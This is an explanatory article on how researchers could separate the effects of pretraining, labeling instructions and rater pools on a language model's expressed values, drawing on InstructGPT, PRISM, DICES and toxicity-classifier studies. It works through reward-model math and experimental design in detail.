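# Experimental designs for separating pretraining, labeling instructions and rater pools as sources of model values

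## Where a model's values can come from, and what it takes to tell

A language model's expressed values are the stances, preferences or rankings it shows on value-laden prompts in a stated test. A test might ask the model two hundred questions about abortion, immigration or religion and count how often it takes one side. If the count is lopsided, the cause may be the text on which developers first trained the model, the instructions they gave to the people who labeled its later training data, or who those people were. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the result, because rewriting the instructions or hiring other raters is fairly cheap, while changing the text means training the model again from the start.

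### The training sequence

Developers first train a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a pretrained or base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

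InstructGPT is a convenient example of those later stages because OpenAI described them at length. OpenAI built it from the base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. One of the paper's sample prompts is "Who was the best human who ever lived?" No fact settles that question, so it is a good one to follow through the sequence.

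A base model might respond to a question with more questions of the same sort. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a contractor writes an answer and the model learns to imitate it. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage. Both the instructions and the contractor can already influence the model's values here. The instructions describe what a good answer looks like, but if the question asks for a person, the contractor decides whether to name a prophet, a physicist or nobody.

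Preference data comes next. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to a prompt, and a contractor ranks them. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gives between six and 36 pairs. Suppose answer A names one physicist and argues for the choice, while answer B declines to choose and lists admired people from several traditions. While collecting training data, OpenAI told its labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. That favors A, because it answers the question. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which gives a labeler who thinks A presents an opinion as fact a reason to prefer B.

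Labelers' own views matter when the instructions don't settle which output is better. The evaluation guidelines told labelers to decide borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and to use their best judgment. Someone who reveres the physicist and someone who finds the choice parochial can both follow that guidance and rank the pair differently. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor for cost reasons, so the label on a contested pair depended on which contractor received it.

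### From rankings to scores

A ranking is not yet something that a model can train on. The usual next step is a reward model: a second model, normally started from a language model, that learns to score answers as the raters would. It rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices, the Bradley–Terry model. Give each answer a positive strength p. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

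P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

Writing each strength as e raised to a score s turns this into

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that the rater chooses A is 1 / (1 + 0.449), or about 0.69. Lambert points out that only the difference matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of its probability, about 0.37 here if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

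The formula also shows how the makeup of a rater pool affects a model. If 90% of one group of raters and 40% of another prefer A, a pool with equal numbers from each prefers A 65% of the time, and the best-fitting score difference is the logarithm of 0.65/0.35, about 0.62. With four raters from the first group for every one from the second, the share rises to 80% and the difference to about 1.39, even though preferences within each group haven't changed.

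The reward model then stands in for the raters. In InstructGPT's last stage, the model answered prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting far from its fine-tuned starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) explains that DPO compares two answers by taking, for each one, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the trained model gives it to the probability the reference model gives it. Both methods measure change from a starting model, so what that model learned in pretraining still has some influence on the result.

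The later stages also used a small share of the computing, at least in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues report 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining GPT-3, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning. That share has grown since. The later stages now include many more rounds of training, and Lambert describes recipes that add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and then merge several specialized models into one. Supervised fine-tuning and some use of preferences are still standard.

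### A notation for the three sources

Ouyang and colleagues traced a model's final behavior to the base model and its training text, the fine-tuning data, and the alignment technique. To state a narrower version of this, let v(b, g, r) be the measured value of a model built from base model b with labeling instructions g and rater pool r. The number v comes from one stated test, such as the share of 200 questions like the one about the best human on which the model names a single person.

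The effect of a source is a difference between two such numbers in which only that source changes:

- effect of the pretrained model: v(b1, g, r) − v(b2, g, r)
- effect of the instructions: v(b, g1, r) − v(b, g2, r)
- effect of the rater pool: v(b, g, r1) − v(b, g, r2)

If a model trained under helpfulness-first instructions names one person on 70% of the questions, and a model with the same base and raters but harmlessness-first instructions does so on 45%, the effect of the instructions is 25 percentage points for that base and rater pool. With another base the effect might be 5 points, a dependence statisticians call an interaction. Two training runs with the same base, instructions and raters can also differ slightly by chance, so a careful experiment repeats its runs.

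In many controlled studies of labeling, the trained model is a small classifier, which sorts texts into categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". The notation applies to classifiers as well as chatbots, but finding an effect in a classifier does not prove that the same effect occurs in a chat model.

Ouyang and colleagues came close to comparing rater pools. They split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of held-out labelers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices were used in training. The test measured how well a reward model predicts choices, not which values a chatbot expresses, so the small gap doesn't show that the choice of raters hardly matters. The groups were also alike, because OpenAI had hired all of these labelers partly for their agreement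 with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% on comparisons and on flagging sensitive speech.

The screening also made the rater pool, r, depend partly on the instructions, g, because the researchers who chose the raters also wrote the instructions and answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. We cannot answer it by studying a pool selected for people whose values match the instructions.

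### Random assignment, crossing and nesting

The remedy is to assign instructions to raters at random. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of 200 raters gets helpfulness-first or harmlessness-first instructions. The two groups will be similar in age, politics, religion and patience, apart from chance differences whose likely size can be calculated. If both groups rate the same answers, a difference in their labels too large to be due to chance is an effect of the instructions. Researchers can then train the same base model once on each set of labels. The difference between the resulting models estimates v(b, g1, r) − v(b, g2, r).

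Without random assignment, a company might give the helpfulness-first instructions to a vendor in Ohio in spring and the harmlessness-first instructions to a vendor in Manila in autumn. If the labels differ, the instructions are only one possible cause, because the raters' countries, the vendors' training and perhaps the news differ too. Each of these is a confounder, something that differs between the compared conditions along with the factor of interest and could itself explain the result. Hiring ten times as many raters at each site would give a more precise estimate of the difference but would not show what caused it.

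Experimenters can assign instructions to people and base models to training runs, but they cannot assign a person's nationality or religion. When they compare rater groups, the most they can do is keep everything else equal, so it matters a great deal which items each group judges. Suppose two groups each judge 100 conversations, and the first marks 30 as harmful and the second 20. If both groups judged the same conversations, differences between conversations cannot explain the gap. This is a crossed design, in which every level of one factor is combined with every level of the other. If each group judged its own 100 conversations, the first group may have been stricter or its conversations may have been worse, and the counts alone don't show which. This is a nested design, in which each item belongs to only one rater or group.

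Nesting is common because it arises naturally when people chat with a model and rate its responses. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people, of whom 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with language models. The participants wrote their own prompts and received no guidelines on what a good response is. This design yields realistic conversations and a record of what different people choose to talk about, but it also ties the prompts to the people who wrote them.

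A crossed design can include all three sources. With two base models, two sets of instructions and two rater pools, researchers train eight models, one for each combination. Researchers can then compute the effect of the instructions four times, once for each pairing of base model and rater pool, and check whether it is consistent.

### Why finished chatbots cannot separate the sources

Comparing existing chatbots would not separate the three sources as the eight models do, because each developer uses its own base model, instructions and raters. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families. The early projects disclosed the most, and their documentation shows how much varied at once.

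| | InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Helpfulness first for training data | Workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they see fit | Harmlessness first on risky prompts, for SFT data |
| Raters | About 40 screened contractors, mostly in Southeast Asia and the US | US crowdworkers, with no filter for agreement | Tested on the guidelines for SFT work; numbers and demographics undisclosed |
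| Source of prompts for preference data | Mostly OpenAI's customers | The raters | The raters |

Suppose one of two such chatbots scores 70% on the test and the other 45%. The 25-point difference, v(b1, g1, r1) − v(b2, g2, r2), combines the effects of three changes. Even if those effects simply added up, which they need not, the difference could come entirely from the pretraining text, or it could be 40 points from the raters and minus 15 from the instructions. Adding a third chatbot does not help, because its pretraining text, instructions and raters (b3, g3 and r3) are all different again.

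Adjusting for the differences afterward would require knowing what they are, and people outside the companies mostly don't. Among the projects Chalkidis surveyed, OpenAI had published full guidelines for its 2022 work, Anthropic had published excerpts, and no other developer had published its full guidelines. Developers reported rater demographics for a few early projects but not in the documentation of recent ones. Even the early figures are limited, since those for InstructGPT come from the 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey. In some of the newest documents surveyed, which cover 2025 models, developers do not state whether or how they used human preference data.

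Public preference datasets are easier to inspect, but they usually include little information about the raters. A survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its main title with Lambert's book, describes a typical entry as a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one, with nothing to identify the rater. Mire and colleagues found limited information about who annotates most of the datasets used for reward models, and Kirk and colleagues list missing rater identifiers and demographics among the gaps that PRISM was meant to fill. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents another exception, a dataset with 3,603 annotators living in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The instructions asked them to label by their own opinion rather than an external rubric. Researchers can use such a dataset to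 vary r by selecting raters, but not to measure the effect of a different g, because every annotator worked under the same one.

### What the three letters leave out

Dividing the influences on a model's values into three sources is a simplification, and v(b, g, r) is shorthand for a measurement that holds many other factors fixed. For example, it leaves out the people who write the SFT demonstrations. They may be the same people as the raters, as in InstructGPT, or different ones. Often, models now write the demonstrations instead. Lambert judges that model-written answers have largely replaced human ones in supervised fine-tuning, while leading laboratories still value human preference data highly. A model that writes demonstrations has its own base, instructions and raters, and some of their influence can pass to the model trained to imitate it.

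The rule for selecting and combining ratings also affects the results, even with the same people and instructions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators and recomputed the results. The majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Developers routinely make such choices. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic's 2022 project dropped comparisons where raters expressed only the weakest preference, whereas Meta used preference strength to train Llama 2's reward model, so that clearer preferences produced wider gaps in score.

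The training algorithm can also affect the result. Two runs on the same pairs may produce different models if one uses PPO and the other DPO, or if one keeps the model closer to its starting point. The algorithm can also make the sources harder to separate. Ouyang and colleagues mixed updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning for the variant they call InstructGPT by default, to stop it from getting worse on standard language tests. That model therefore learned from pretraining text both before the raters were involved and alongside their judgments.

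## PRISM: training on groups whose members wrote their own prompts

PRISM links every rating to the person who gave it, so researchers can use it to look for an effect of the rater pool. They can train one copy of a model on American participants' ratings and another on Chilean participants' ratings, then compare the two. But PRISM has a nested design, in which participants rate responses to prompts they wrote themselves, so the two training sets contain different conversations as well as different judgments.

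### Who took part and what they rated

Kirk and colleagues recruited their 1,500 participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They were English speakers born in 75 countries. For the United States and the United Kingdom, the researchers requested samples that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and got 386 Americans and 341 Britons. Elsewhere, they limited the number of people from each country so that countries with many Prolific users wouldn't dominate. Most national groups are therefore small. Chile has 65 participants, Mexico has 69, and no country in continental Europe has more than 18.

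Even the two large samples did not quite match the census. Subsets of 230 Americans and 243 Britons, selected later, come closer, although the American subset still has too many White participants.

Each participant first completed a survey about their demographics, their values and the behavior they wanted from AI. The researchers then asked for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the participant and two about something controversial. Up to four models, drawn from a set of 21, answered each opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, producing two answers to rate at each later turn. PRISM contains 68,371 rated answers. Researchers have since used its prompts for other purposes, including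 testing how one model's values change during training.

### What different groups talked about

Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the opening prompts into 22 topics, which covered about 70% of them. For each topic, they estimated how a participant's age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth changed the probability of raising it, holding the type of conversation fixed. About 11% of these demographic effects were significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ identity more often than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel, Black participants asked less about climate change than White participants did, and people from almost every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

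These differences are real but modest. On average, demographics and conversation type together explained only 3% of the variation in whether a prompt belonged to a given topic. In 84% of the clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", the participants were at least as varied as a random sample would be, allowing for chance. Many of the exceptions concerned national issues, such as gun laws among White Americans, Brexit and Scottish independence among White Britons, and Mexican and Chilean politics among Latin Americans. Training data from different countries will overlap least on subjects of this kind.

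### How topics and answers affect a reward model

Suppose two groups have identical tastes. Members of both choose the longer of two answers 80% of the time when the question is about cooking and 30% of the time when it is about politics. If three quarters of the first group's conversations are about cooking and the rest are about politics, its members choose the longer answer 67.5% of the time overall. If the second group's proportions are reversed, its members do so 42.5% of the time. A reward model that learned only from length would favor long answers if trained on the first group and short ones if trained on the second, although the groups agree about every question. A more capable reward model could learn that the topic matters, but the first group would give it few political conversations.

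The answers that people see can also change what a reward model learns. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, showed this with UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each model answer on several qualities. They generated all the choices with one formula, which gave three quarters of the weight to following instructions and one quarter to truthfulness, so the preferences were the same in every training set. They varied only the correlation between the two qualities. They tested the reward models on answers where a high score on one quality tended to come with a low score on the other. Accuracy was 64.5% when the qualities were uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9.

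In PRISM, participants' ratings determine which model writes the answers after the opening turn. The questions participants ask also affect the answers they rate. For example, Kirk and colleagues found that participants gave refusals lower scores, so a group that asks more questions that models refuse will supply more evidence against refusing, even if its members dislike refusals no more than anyone else.

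The same problem affects simple rankings of the 21 models. Kirk and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly, so men could appear to dislike GPT-4. In the PRISM data, Llama 2 7B ranked seven places lower among participants born in Asia than it did overall. The researchers had equalized the mix of conversation types before ranking the models, but Asian participants could still have asked about different things within each type.

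To put this in the notation of the previous section, let q stand for the prompts and answers that a group rated. Comparing models trained on two PRISM groups gives

v(b, g, r1, q1) − v(b, g, r2, q2),

whereas the effect of the rater pool requires the same q in both terms.

### When the bias can be removed

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the problem in the language of medical trials. The treatment is a prompt with two answers, and the outcome is the rater's choice between them. Each rater has a potential choice for every treatment, but researchers observe choices only for the few treatments the rater receives. If researchers assign treatments at random, the observed choices are representative of the rest. If people write their own prompts, a personal trait may influence both the treatment and the choice. In the paper's example, a medical expert asks about niche subjects, receives answers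 full of jargon and also likes jargon more than other people do.

When the dataset records the trait, as PRISM records nationality, researchers can analyze each group separately. Two conditions must then hold. Within a group, the people who receive a given treatment must not differ systematically in their preferences from those who don't. There must also be overlap, meaning that every group has some chance of receiving every treatment:

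0 < P(x, y, y′ | c) < 1,

where x is the prompt, y and y′ are the answers and c is the group. Because no dataset could include every possible text, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar relax the second condition to cover features of the text, such as topic, tone and length.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used Anthropic's public preference data to test what happens when the prompts judged by each standard don't overlap. In the original dataset, raters judging helpfulness mostly saw requests for help, while raters judging harmlessness saw attempts to elicit harmful answers. Other researchers had since added synthetic labels so that each pair of answers was rated on both standards, which let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the type of prompt matched the standard. When the two always matched in training, all three of their reward models scored below 55% on mismatched examples, barely better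 than guessing. Accuracy rose as matches became less frequent in training. A design with a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each standard did better than one that received the standard as an extra input. Training the representation to discard information about the standard helped further, but neither change made up for a complete lack of overlap.

PRISM is much less extreme than that, because its groups share most of their topics. The result applies more directly to subjects that only one nationality raised. For example, a reward model trained on British conversations about Scottish independence and Mexican conversations about Mexican politics has little basis for predicting what Mexicans would think of an answer about Scottish independence.

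### Matching, reweighting and shared items

The simplest remedy is to compare groups only on topics that both raised, but this leaves little data. PRISM has 158 conversations on abortion, and a proportional share for the 65 Chileans would be about seven. The topics are also broad. The one on elections covers Donald Trump, the British Conservatives and Australia's referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. People who choose to discuss abortion may also hold stronger views on it than their compatriots, so even when topics match, a few Chilean volunteers may not represent Chileans in general.

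Closer matching leaves even less data, as Kirk and colleagues found just 40 cases in which at least two participants rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt, many of them greetings. The gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 35 points. For example, three people gave the answer "yes" to "Does God exist?" scores of 71, 17 and 17. When the same person rated identical answers from two or more models, the gap averaged about 6 points, so most of the disagreement between people was probably genuine. But 40 cases are far too few to compare countries, and they include only participants who chose the same prompt as someone else.

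Reweighting balances the topics and keeps more of the data. If abortion makes up 4% of one group's conversations and 1% of another's, a researcher who wants 2% in both gives each abortion conversation a weight of 0.5 in the first group and 2 in the second. But doubling a conversation's weight adds no information about what other members of the group think, and a topic that a group never raised can't be reweighted. Reweighting by topic also doesn't remove differences between the groups in the answers or in who chose to raise the topic.

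The most thorough remedy is to have every group rate the same prompts and answers, as in the DICES dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random allocation of such items across a representative population as the gold standard. It breaks the link between what people ask and what they prefer, but it requires many more ratings. It also has raters judge answers to questions they did not ask and may not care about. A set of items drawn mostly from American conversations could miss the subjects on which Chileans disagree with Americans. Finally, the groups may differ in age or education, so even a difference in their ratings of the same items may not be due to nationality.

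### Training on a panel chosen by lottery

Kirk and colleagues showed that the makeup of a panel matters even when its members only choose among existing models. In simulations with the US sample, the models chosen by panels of 100 White participants got higher ratings from the sample as a whole than those chosen by representative panels, but lower ratings from non-White participants. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained models on different selections of PRISM raters. Sortition is selection by lottery, which organizers of citizens' assemblies combine with quotas so that the members resemble the public.

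The researchers set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age to match US adults. The largest panel that met them had 145 members. They drew one such panel and trained on its ratings alone, which they call the Hard Panel condition. In the Soft Panel condition, they kept the full pool and weighted each rater by their probability of selection. The two are closely related. If L_i is the average training loss on rater i's choices and π_i is that rater's probability of selection, the average loss over all possible panels is

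(1/145) Σ π_i L_i,

which is exactly the loss in the Soft Panel condition.

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train three base models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They tested the trained models using 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and then ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter models. A model earns 4 points each time it ranks first and none when it ranks last.

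| Condition | Raters | Training pairs | Approximate uses of each pair | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | none | 1.49 |

The Hard Panel model beat the full-pool model in 61.8% of comparisons and the US-representative model in 57.6%. The Soft Panel model beat the full-pool model in only 52.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.6% to 53.4%. The five conditions ranked in the same order at all three model sizes.

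Demographic balance probably doesn't explain most of the Hard Panel's lead. The Soft Panel has the same demographic target but beats the full pool by only 0.08 points, compared with the Hard Panel's 0.53. The Soft Panel's weights also come from the same lottery, which weakens Sana and colleagues' suggestion that the Hard Panel beat the US-representative subset because the lottery protects people in scarce demographic categories and treats similar people equally. Being more American can't explain the Hard Panel's lead either, because only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US study.

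Repetition is another possible explanation. Every model received 3,538 updates, so the smaller datasets were repeated many more times, and the two conditions with the most repetition came first and second. Sana and colleagues warn that the Hard Panel and US-representative models also moved further from the base model than the other two did. They retrained these models for only 2,200 and 2,100 updates, until the total change in their parameters was about the same as in the full-pool and Soft Panel models. The order did not change, and the Hard Panel's lead over the full pool fell only from 0.53 to 0.50. This is good evidence against larger parameter changes as the explanation for the ranking. It does not rule out an effect of repetition, because even the shortened run used each of the Hard Panel's pairs about 12 times.

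It would have been useful to compare this model with one trained, with the same amount of repetition, on data from 145 people drawn from PRISM without quotas. Drawing several panels by lottery would also have helped, since the confidence intervals reflect variation in GPT-5.2's rankings but not variation between the panels the lottery could have picked. The experiment is reasonable evidence that this panel's data produced better answers, as judged by GPT-5.2 against the 75 principles. But because selecting raters also selected their conversations, it can't separate the effect of the panel's preferences from the effect of its prompts.

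### Four countries and a very small model

Two researchers tried to compare countries more directly. They wanted to find out whether a model could absorb a country's opinions from neutral conversations. Using DPO, they trained four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model from a chat-capable family, on PRISM ratings from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, with one copy for each country. They used only the conversations in which participants could talk about anything. Each copy trained on about 600 pairs, each made up of the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to a prompt.

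The researchers tested the models on GlobalOpinionsQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international surveys with the distribution of answers in each country. They compared these distributions with each model's probabilities for the answer options, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. All four models scored about 0.74 for American and British opinion and between 0.70 and 0.72 for Chilean and Mexican opinion. The "own-country advantage", a model's match with its own country minus its average match with the other three, was about +0.02 for the US and UK models, −0.03 for the Chilean one and −0.02 for the Mexican one, and every confidence interval included zero.

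That measure would produce much the same pattern if the raters' country had no effect. For example, if a single model scored 0.74 for the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.71 for Chile and Mexico, its advantage would be 0.74 − 0.72, or +0.02, when labeled American and 0.71 − 0.73, or −0.02, when labeled Chilean. Comparing different models on the same country's opinions is more informative. On Chilean opinion, the UK model beat the Chilean model by 0.0024, a tiny difference in the wrong direction.

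The US and UK models differed slightly in style. Of 22 features of their writing, three differed reliably. The US model used more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the UK model used more question marks. A classifier given all 22 features identified the right model 52.7% of the time on average, but its accuracy ranged from about 46% to 61% across five rounds of testing, so it was not reliably better than chance. The three differences need not reflect national taste, because Britons and Americans may have asked for different things and so rated answers with different formatting.

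A null result on this scale is evidence that a few hundred ordinary conversations don't easily produce a large effect. It is weak evidence about larger models, longer training or conversations about contested values, which the researchers deliberately left out. The 600 Chilean pairs also came from at most about 65 people, so they carry less information about Chile than 600 independent opinions would. It is also unclear whether the test could have detected a change in opinion. To check, the researchers could have trained the same model on 600 pairs that openly favored one country's views, and repeated each run to measure how much the scores vary by chance. The null result would be stronger evidence if those pairs had shifted the survey answers and the neutral conversations had not.

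## DICES: the same conversations rated by every group

DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) avoids PRISM's main problem because every group rates the same conversations. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two collections, both sampled from about 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply and saw the earlier turns for context.

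In DICES-350, the smaller collection, 123 raters in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, leaving 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters. DICES-990 has 990 conversations and 173 raters in India and the United States. Each rater saw only some of the conversations, but every conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, compared with three to five in most labeling projects.

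Raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation in DICES-350 and 24 in DICES-990. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and company policy on polarizing topics and endorsements. Raters could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and a single "Yes" made the overall rating unsafe. By this rule, 33% of the ratings in DICES-350 were unsafe and just over 60% were safe.

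The rule magnifies small differences between raters. A rater who mistakenly answered "Yes" to each of the 16 questions 1% of the time would call about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe. At an error rate of 2%, the figure would be about 28%.

### What shared conversations remove

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from DICES-350 in which a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person returns. Seventy percent of the Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. Both groups saw the same reply, but chance could still produce a few gaps this large among 350 conversations, so one striking example is not strong evidence.

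A simple model shows what the crossed design achieves. Suppose the rating that person i in group k gives to conversation j is

y = c_j + t_k + a_i + e_ij,

where c_j is how bad the conversation is, t_k is the group's typical strictness, a_i is how much stricter the person is than the group, and e_ij is everything else. If two groups rate all the same conversations, the difference between their average ratings is

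(t_1 − t_2) + (ā_1 − ā_2) + (ē_1 − ē_2),

where a bar marks an average. The conversations' own badness, c_j, has canceled out. In a nested design, it would remain as a fourth difference.

Differences between individual raters do not fully average out in groups this small. Suppose the share of conversations that people call unsafe has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points within each group. The averages of 25 White and 23 Black raters would then typically differ by about 6 points even if the two populations had identical views. Adding raters would reduce this error, but adding conversations would not. For comparing groups, the sample size of DICES-350 is therefore its 104 raters rather than its 36,400 overall ratings.

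The groups also differ in gender balance. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters are women, compared with nine of the 21 Asian raters. The quality filter removed 14 men but only five women, and no Latine raters. Homan and colleagues list an unusually high rate of disagreement with other raters as one of the warning signs. The researchers checked suspicious cases by hand, but a filter like this can remove sincere dissenters along with careless workers.

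### Training one scoring model per group

A researcher could use DICES-350 to measure the effect of the rater pool on a trained model as follows:

1. Choose 20 Black and 20 White raters with the same balance of men and women.
2. For each conversation, calculate the share s of each group that called the reply unsafe.
3. Set aside 70 conversations for testing. Train two copies of the same base model on the other 280, one on each group's shares. Each copy reads a conversation and predicts a probability p that a rater will call it unsafe. The training penalty is −[s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)], which is smallest when p equals s.
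4. Have both models score the 70 test conversations and compare their predictions.
5. Shuffle the group labels among the 40 raters, train again, and repeat this many times. The results show how far two models would differ because of individual raters and randomness in training.

If the real groups produce a larger difference than nearly all the shuffled ones, the makeup of the pool has changed the model. In the notation of the earlier sections, the experiment estimates v(b, g, r1, q) − v(b, g, r2, q), with the same conversations, q, in both terms. The experiment can't show whether race itself or something correlated with it, such as income or region, is responsible.

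Training a chatbot on these ratings is harder than training a scoring model. DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, and DICES has only one rated reply per conversation. The researcher could write a polite refusal as the second answer and mark it as preferred whenever a group rated the original reply unsafe. But no DICES rater judged that refusal, so the preference would partly be the researcher's own.

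The alternative is to use each group's scoring model as a reward model for a chatbot. But 280 conversations, most of them provocations, may be too few to train a model for this purpose. The scoring models also cover only safety, and a useless reply can be safe, so the chatbot would need a separate reward for helpfulness, identical for both groups.

### Toxicity classifiers from three rater pools

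Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, ran a similar experiment and extended it to trained models, although these were small classifiers, not chatbots. A vendor recruited three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: people who identified as African American, people who identified as LGBTQ, and a control pool who identified as neither. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions correctly. The researchers left ambiguous examples about the two identities out of the screening to avoid imposing a correct answer on the question they were studying.

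All three pools rated the same 25,500 online news comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. Five people from each pool rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic".

The pools were about equally strict overall. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and did not differ significantly from those of the African American pool. But on about 12% of comments, the control pool's average rating was at least one point away from that of each other pool, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the averages matched exactly.

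Some of that disagreement must come from differences between individual raters. If ratings of a comment within one pool have a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings of two random panels of five from that pool would differ by at least a point about 11% of the time. Raters within each pool may also disagree more on comments about identity, which would produce more chance gaps on those comments. Comparing two panels from the same pool would show how much of the 12% to attribute to identity.

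Goyal and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on each pool's ratings. All three started from a version of BERT, an early language model, further pretrained on online conversations. The table shows each classifier's AUC on three existing tests. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one.

| Test | Control | LGBTQ | African American |
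|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a set of hate speech test cases | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments, the source of the news comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The LGBTQ pool's classifier did best on two tests and worst on the third. Other people supplied the correct answers for these tests, so a high score means agreement with those people, not necessarily better judgment. The researchers trained only one classifier per pool, so it is also unclear how much the scores would change if they repeated the training.

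The classifiers differed more clearly on selected comments. The control classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.52 to a comment objecting to the idea that gay marriage is a sin, while the LGBTQ pool's classifier gave it 0.12. For a comment listing homicides by race, the control classifier's score was 0.18 and the African American pool's was 0.39. Because Goyal and colleagues chose them from the largest disagreements, these examples show what kind of difference can occur but not how common it is.

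### The group and the individual

People in the same demographic group often disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with everyone else. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measured this in DICES-350 by dividing the agreement within a group by its agreement with outsiders. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. The ratios for single categories of age, gender and race ranged from 0.87 for Asian raters to 1.14 for Latine raters, and only the Latine ratio was statistically significant. Even among Latine raters, agreement was 0.215 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

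Combining race and gender produced more extreme ratios, including 1.26 for White men and 0.54 for Asian women, who agreed with outsiders more than with each other. Each of these two groups has nine members, and only the result for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Homan and colleagues analyzed both DICES collections together and also found that race and gender mattered more in combination. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe.

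In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn such patterns. They trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of scoring layer used in reward models, to predict each person's ratings in DICES-350 and four other datasets. They gave some versions only the text and others the text plus the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

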